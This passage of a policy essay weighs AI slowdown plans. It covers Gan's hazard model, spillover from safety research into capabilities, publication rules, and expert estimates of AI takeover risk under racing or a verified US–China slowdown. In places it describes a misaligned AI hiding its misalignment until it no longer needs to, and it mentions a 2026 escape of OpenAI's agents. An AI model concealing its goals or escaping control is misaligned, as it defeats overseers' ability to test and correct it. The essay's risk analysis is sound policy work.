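The left side is the hazard that the project's knowledge removes, and the right side is the hazard that earlier capability adds. At the start of Gan's scenario, bringing AI forward by a month adds about 0.117 to the hazard.

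Suppose a project removes 3 percent of later hazard, or 0.042. If it has no effect on capabilities, it lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 73.9 percent. If it also brings AI forward by a week, that adds 0.027 to the hazard, and the probability falls only to 74.6 percent. Two weeks would add 0.054, and the probability would rise to 75.3 percent. The two effects cancel out if the project brings AI forward by about 11 days.

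Because w is small here, researchers have to learn about as much from a project that brings advanced AI a month closer as they would have learned from all other safety research in that month. The more productive the rest of the field is, the harder this is for one project to achieve. If other safety research is so unproductive that m · A is below w, reaching advanced AI sooner is safer even if researchers learn nothing from the project.

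Habryka's estimates imply that RLHF brought capabilities forward by at least four to eight weeks, so it would have had to remove about 7 to 14 percent of later hazard to be worthwhile. If it brought them forward by only a few days, about 1 percent would have been enough. Both thresholds are probably too high, since they assume that researchers in 2023 learned as much in a month as Gan expects them to learn during the takeoff period.

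### Steady spillover from safety chips

Gan also considers a company whose safety research always speeds up capability. Each chip it uses for safety advances capability a fifth as much as a chip used for capability research. If the company raises the share of its chips used for safety from 5 to 14.5 percent by using fewer to serve customers, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58.7 percent. If safety research did not speed up capability, the probability would fall to 58.1 percent.

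The difference is small because capability research already has half of the company's chips. The spillover speeds up capability research by only about 2 percent, while safety researchers learn 35 percent faster. Even if a safety chip advanced capability as much as a capability chip, the same equations would give a risk of about 61 percent, still far below 75 percent.

A regulator who knows about the spillover can do better than would be possible without it, because the company finishes sooner and customers lose less. The regulator can then require more safety research within the same limit on customers' losses. The best rule Gan tested for this case leaves a risk of about 53 percent. A regulator who doesn't know whether spillover exists can miss the best available result by up to 5.9 points, far more than the shortfall from not knowing how productive safety research is.

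Spillover matters much more once a rule has cut capability research to almost nothing. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use at least 70 percent of their chips for customers and 25 percent for safety, leaving 5 percent for capability research. It assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5 percent of the chips on capability research. That would double the effective amount of capability research and, by Gan's square-root rule, make capability progress about 41 percent faster.

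These calculations also assume that spillover comes steadily in small amounts. But RLHF was a single method with a large effect, and an average over many projects is little help in estimating the chance of another method like it.

### Making companies publish safety research

A company that has to use a quarter of its chips for safety could do capability research and call it safety. To address this, the AI Futures Project would make companies publish the code and results from those chips, or donate the computing power to outside safety nonprofits. The idea comes partly from Evan Hubinger. If a company used the chips to improve its models and published the work, its competitors could use the results too, without having spent any of their own computing power. Auditors could mostly check whether the company had published the work, rather than decide whether each experiment was about safety.

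However, companies would keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them. Researchers might then study models that differ in important ways from the ones people need to worry about, and their findings might not carry over.

The AI Futures Project therefore suggests letting companies keep some code secret, such as anything that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask auditors to approve further exceptions, but companies would still have to disclose any progress on capability. The minimum for safety research would start at about 5 percent of chips, low enough to do little harm if companies used them all for capability, and rise to perhaps 25 percent once the rules worked. Alternatively, auditors could check that the research was really about safety, estimate how much it would improve the company's own models, and adjust the minimum based on that estimate.

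Publishing research removes a company's private reward for disguising capability research as safety research, but it can make accidental spillover worse. If honest safety researchers discover something that also improves models, every competitor gets it, including those in China. The AI Futures Project is less keen on publishing all AI research if only the United States slows down, though it says this depends on whether Chinese companies would steal the methods anyway. OpenAI's researchers published their work on RLHF from 2017, and other companies were free to use it.

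## Estimates of the risk a slowdown would remove

Gan's calculations mostly start from a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, but nobody has measured that chance. The figure comes from the AI Futures Project, which offered it "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. Other estimates go as low as 5 percent, while some researchers expect extinction.

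### Where 75 and 40 percent come from

In the example, independent assessors judge that a full-speed takeoff has a 75 percent chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover. Enforced risk limits reduce this to about 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China. The group converts the 40 percent into a limit of roughly 1 percent a month for each of three companies, but this limit keeps the total near 40 percent only if takeoff still lasts about 18 months. If the limits stretched takeoff to 30 months, as Gan assumes, each company would have to average about 0.6 percent a month.

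It is also hard to say when a takeover has happened. The AI Futures Project considers late thresholds, such as a billion deaths, and early ones, such as a chief executive losing the ability to turn off the company's own data centre. It prefers the early ones because governments could still act at that point. But people might recover from some early losses of control, so estimates that use an early threshold should usually be higher than those that count only deaths.

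### Estimates for different plans

Lifland made a fuller set of estimates for a supplement to *AI 2040*, the scenario that presents Plan A. Hamamoto (2026) reproduces them in *What Is AI 2040?*. Each estimate is Lifland's median across good and bad ways of carrying out a plan that begins in early 2029. Takeoff here means the period from AI that fully automates coding to AI capable of taking over.

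The last column of the table is a comparison with Gan's equation. It treats the extra time under each plan as a pause at the start of takeoff and changes nothing else.

| Plan | Length of takeoff | Chance of AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance of catastrophe in Gan's equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race at nearly full speed | 1 year | 75% | 10% | 75% |
| Leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 60% | 20% | 71% |
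| Domestic regulation | 1.5 years | 55% | 25% | 57% |
| Sabotage of China's AI programme, with the extra lead spent on safety | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 25% | 18 to 40% |
| Verified slowdown with China (Plan A) | 6 years | 28% | 42% | 3% |

Lifland's estimate of the risk falls by 15 points when the leading company uses part of its lead for safety, although takeoff lasts only about a month longer. In Gan's equation, an extra month lowers the risk by about 4 points. The comparison is rough because Gan's takeoff period has a different length and end point, but Lifland must expect most of the benefit to come from something other than delay, such as a bigger safety effort or more careful management.

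For long slowdowns, the estimates differ in the opposite direction. Five extra years nearly eliminate the risk in Gan's equation, whereas Lifland still gives Plan A a 28 percent chance of ending in takeover. Lifland's medians allow for bad implementations, and a deal might collapse after countries have accumulated chips, a buildup that worries Forethought. Safety researchers may also run out of easier problems. It seems unwise to assume that research will keep removing 8.3 percent of the remaining risk every month for years.

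Lifland's figure for domestic regulation is also 15 points higher than the 40 percent in the AI Futures Project's example. The example assumes a well-run system of risk limits, while the category in the table includes regulation that slows AI by as little as two months. The fall from 75 to 40 percent is therefore an estimate for regulation that goes well by the group's own standards.

Avoiding takeover doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Under Plan A, Lifland estimates a 72 percent chance of avoiding takeover but only a 42 percent chance of a great future. Some of the futures that avoid takeover without being great may merely be disappointing, but others could include a permanent dictatorship, which might count as an existential catastrophe. The takeover column may therefore understate existential risk under every plan.

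These estimates all assume that governments or companies try the plan. According to Hamamoto, five of the scenario's authors put the chance of Plan A happening at 3 to 15 percent, and of the race at 25 to 50 percent. All five thought the race was the most likely path. On Lifland's figures, the chance of takeover is 47 percentage points lower under Plan A than in the race, so a campaign that moved ten points of probability from the race to Plan A would lower the overall chance of takeover by 4.7 points. That would still be a major achievement.

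### How far the authors disagree

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than a race, sabotage or a slowdown in the United States alone. He has reason to doubt the numbers, since his comparison gives a 60 percent chance of takeover if the leading company spends part of its lead, while the scenario's text gives his estimate as about 50 percent.

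His co-authors differ by much more. Kokotajlo puts the chance of takeover in the race at 90 percent, while Ryan Greenblatt, another of the six authors, puts it at 45. If the leading company spends part of its lead on safety, Kokotajlo and Larsen put the chance at roughly 70 percent, Dean at about 50, Halstead at about a third and Greenblatt at about 20. The two sets of estimates rest on somewhat different assumptions, but Kokotajlo and Greenblatt seem to expect this modest step to reduce the risk by similar amounts, about 20 and 25 percentage points.

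They disagree far more about the benefit of Plan A, because they disagree about how dangerous the race would be. Their estimates of the risk of takeover under Plan A all lie between 19 and 30 percent. Compared with the race, Plan A removes at least 60 percentage points of risk by Kokotajlo's estimates and at most 26 by Greenblatt's.

Kokotajlo explains his pessimism in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He thinks a misaligned system that understood its situation might hide its misalignment until it no longer needed to, so developers couldn't count on finding failures by testing. They might also have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and restart training with a different design, which would take time. He doubts human researchers could solve alignment by themselves in a decade. He finds it plausible that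 a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, would need a few years.

Much of his estimate therefore depends on whether developers can get trustworthy AI researchers before building something dangerous. Someone who expects that to be easy could accept the rest of his argument and still give a much lower estimate.

Kokotajlo's 15 percent chance of "total catastrophe" under Plan A is lower than any of the authors' estimates of the chance of takeover under that plan. He may mean something worse than takeover, since people could survive a takeover. But readers who see only the percentages could easily think he had changed his mind.

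### Lower and higher estimates

In a 2022 forecast that Gan cites, the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25 percent chance of misaligned AI takeover by 2100. Gan also cites surveys of AI researchers, published by Grace and colleagues in 2025, with medians of 5 to 10 percent. A median of 5 percent means that at least half the respondents gave 5 percent or less, but we can't tell from it how worried the rest were.

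The AI Futures Project's 75 percent estimate is conditional on a full-speed takeoff, while Samotsvety's 25 percent covers everything that might happen before 2100, including futures where people slow AI down or never build such capable systems. Someone who thought a full-speed takeoff had a one-in-three chance of happening this century, and that AI was otherwise safe, could consistently give both estimates. But anyone who considers such a takeoff likely would have to put its risk much closer to 25 percent to agree with Samotsvety.

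Both lower estimates also predate the events of 2026. The escape of OpenAI's agents, or the growing role of AI in its own development, might have changed some respondents' minds. But it would be a mistake to raise the estimates for that reason, because researchers who already expected such incidents would have little reason to change their answers.

At the other end, *The Problem* (MIRI's Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) calls human extinction "the expected outcome" if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. It quotes Geoffrey Hinton as saying that a 10 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years would be reasonable, and as saying in April 2024 that he thought the existential threat was more than 50 percent. The second remark has no 20-year limit and may cover more than extinction, so the two figures don't necessarily contradict each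 other.

Opinion inside the AI companies is harder to quantify. More than 1,000 employees signed the July letter asking for tools to pace AI development, but someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 5 percent could sign it as readily as someone who puts it at 75 percent. The letter is therefore weak evidence for any of these figures.

### Checking the estimates

Nobody can test these estimates by comparing a world that raced with one that slowed down. A world where the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown probably also has unusually capable governments, which would help it in other ways. Some of the 47-point gap between the race and Plan A could therefore reflect the kind of world that adopts Plan A rather than the effect of the plan itself, and a campaign that pushed a reluctant government into signing might reduce risk by less than 47 points.

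The sources aren't independent either. Lifland and his co-authors worked on the same scenario, and Gan took the main figures from the same group. Gan's equation gives 57 percent for six extra months, close to the 55 percent in Lifland's table for domestic regulation. The match isn't independent confirmation, because Gan chose the productivity of safety research to reproduce the group's judgment that risk limits would cut the danger to 40 percent, which made some agreement likely.

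People can at least check forecasts about the pace of AI. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded AI 2027, a scenario their group had published the year before. They found that AI progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as they had assumed. A provisional update through July 2026 raised this to about 75 percent. They had also expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its nearest rival, but it was two months ahead at most.

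The group deserves credit for publishing its errors. The second error matters for the plans because a company only two months ahead has very little time for safety work before it loses its lead, which makes regulation that binds all the companies look better by comparison. But accuracy about the pace of AI is weak evidence about whether a takeover is 75 percent likely, and grading forecasts can't settle that figure before the danger arrives.

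### If the danger is much smaller

Nobody can settle how high the risk is at full speed, so it is useful to know how much the estimates depend on it. Gan reruns the main scenario with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent, assuming that a year's pause still cuts the cumulative hazard by the same proportion. The second and third columns below show what this implies for a pause at the start of takeoff. The last column gives the monthly risk limit that would use up a year's lead.

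| Risk at full speed | After a year's pause, if safety research works | After a year's pause, if nobody learns anything | Matching limit for each of three companies, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40% | 76% | 1.6% |
| 25% | 10% | 25.4% | 0.34% |
| 10% | 3.8% | 10.2% | 0.12% |
| 5% | 1.9% | 5.1% | 0.06% |

When the starting risk is lower, the pause removes fewer percentage points of risk but a larger share of the total. At a starting risk of 5 percent, a useful pause still removes more than three points, while a wasted one adds only a tenth of a point. The best time to start a pause doesn't depend on the starting risk. To promise both a risk limit and a deadline, a regulator needs safety research to reach a minimum productivity, which also stays the same provided the limit falls with the starting risk.

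Gan makes every hazard smaller by the same factor, so these results don't change. The threshold for a worthwhile pause is the hazard of waiting divided by the hazard ahead, so it stays at 0.17 percent a month.

However, people may have other reasons for a low estimate. Someone might think the first system of the takeoff period is as dangerous as Gan assumes but the later ones are much safer, which would put the full-speed risk at 5 percent. To justify a pause, research would then have to remove about 4.6 percent of the later hazard each month. Gan's figure of 8.3 percent is still above that, but half that rate would be too low. Asking people why they think the risk is low may therefore be more useful than asking for another percentage.

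A monthly risk limit is much more sensitive to the baseline risk estimate. The matching limit is about 27 times as strict for a baseline of 5 percent as for one of 75 percent. If the true risk were 10 percent, the AI Futures Project's limit of 1 percent a month would hardly slow anyone until takeoff was nearly over. Assessors who disagree about the baseline would therefore disagree about whether a company was breaking the rule. A cap on research chips avoids this problem because an auditor can count chips without estimating the risk of extinction.

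Whether a slowdown is worthwhile also depends on how high the risk would be without one. In Gan's model, an agreement between two countries already lasts only days at a 25 percent risk. By Bostrom's equation, waiting is never worthwhile for people alive today at a 5 percent risk if research removes only a tenth of the remaining danger each year, even with the lower death rate that Carlsmith prefers. At the same 5 percent risk, waiting is worthwhile if research is as productive as Gan assumes, or if future generations count equally and the background risk is 0.1 percent a year.
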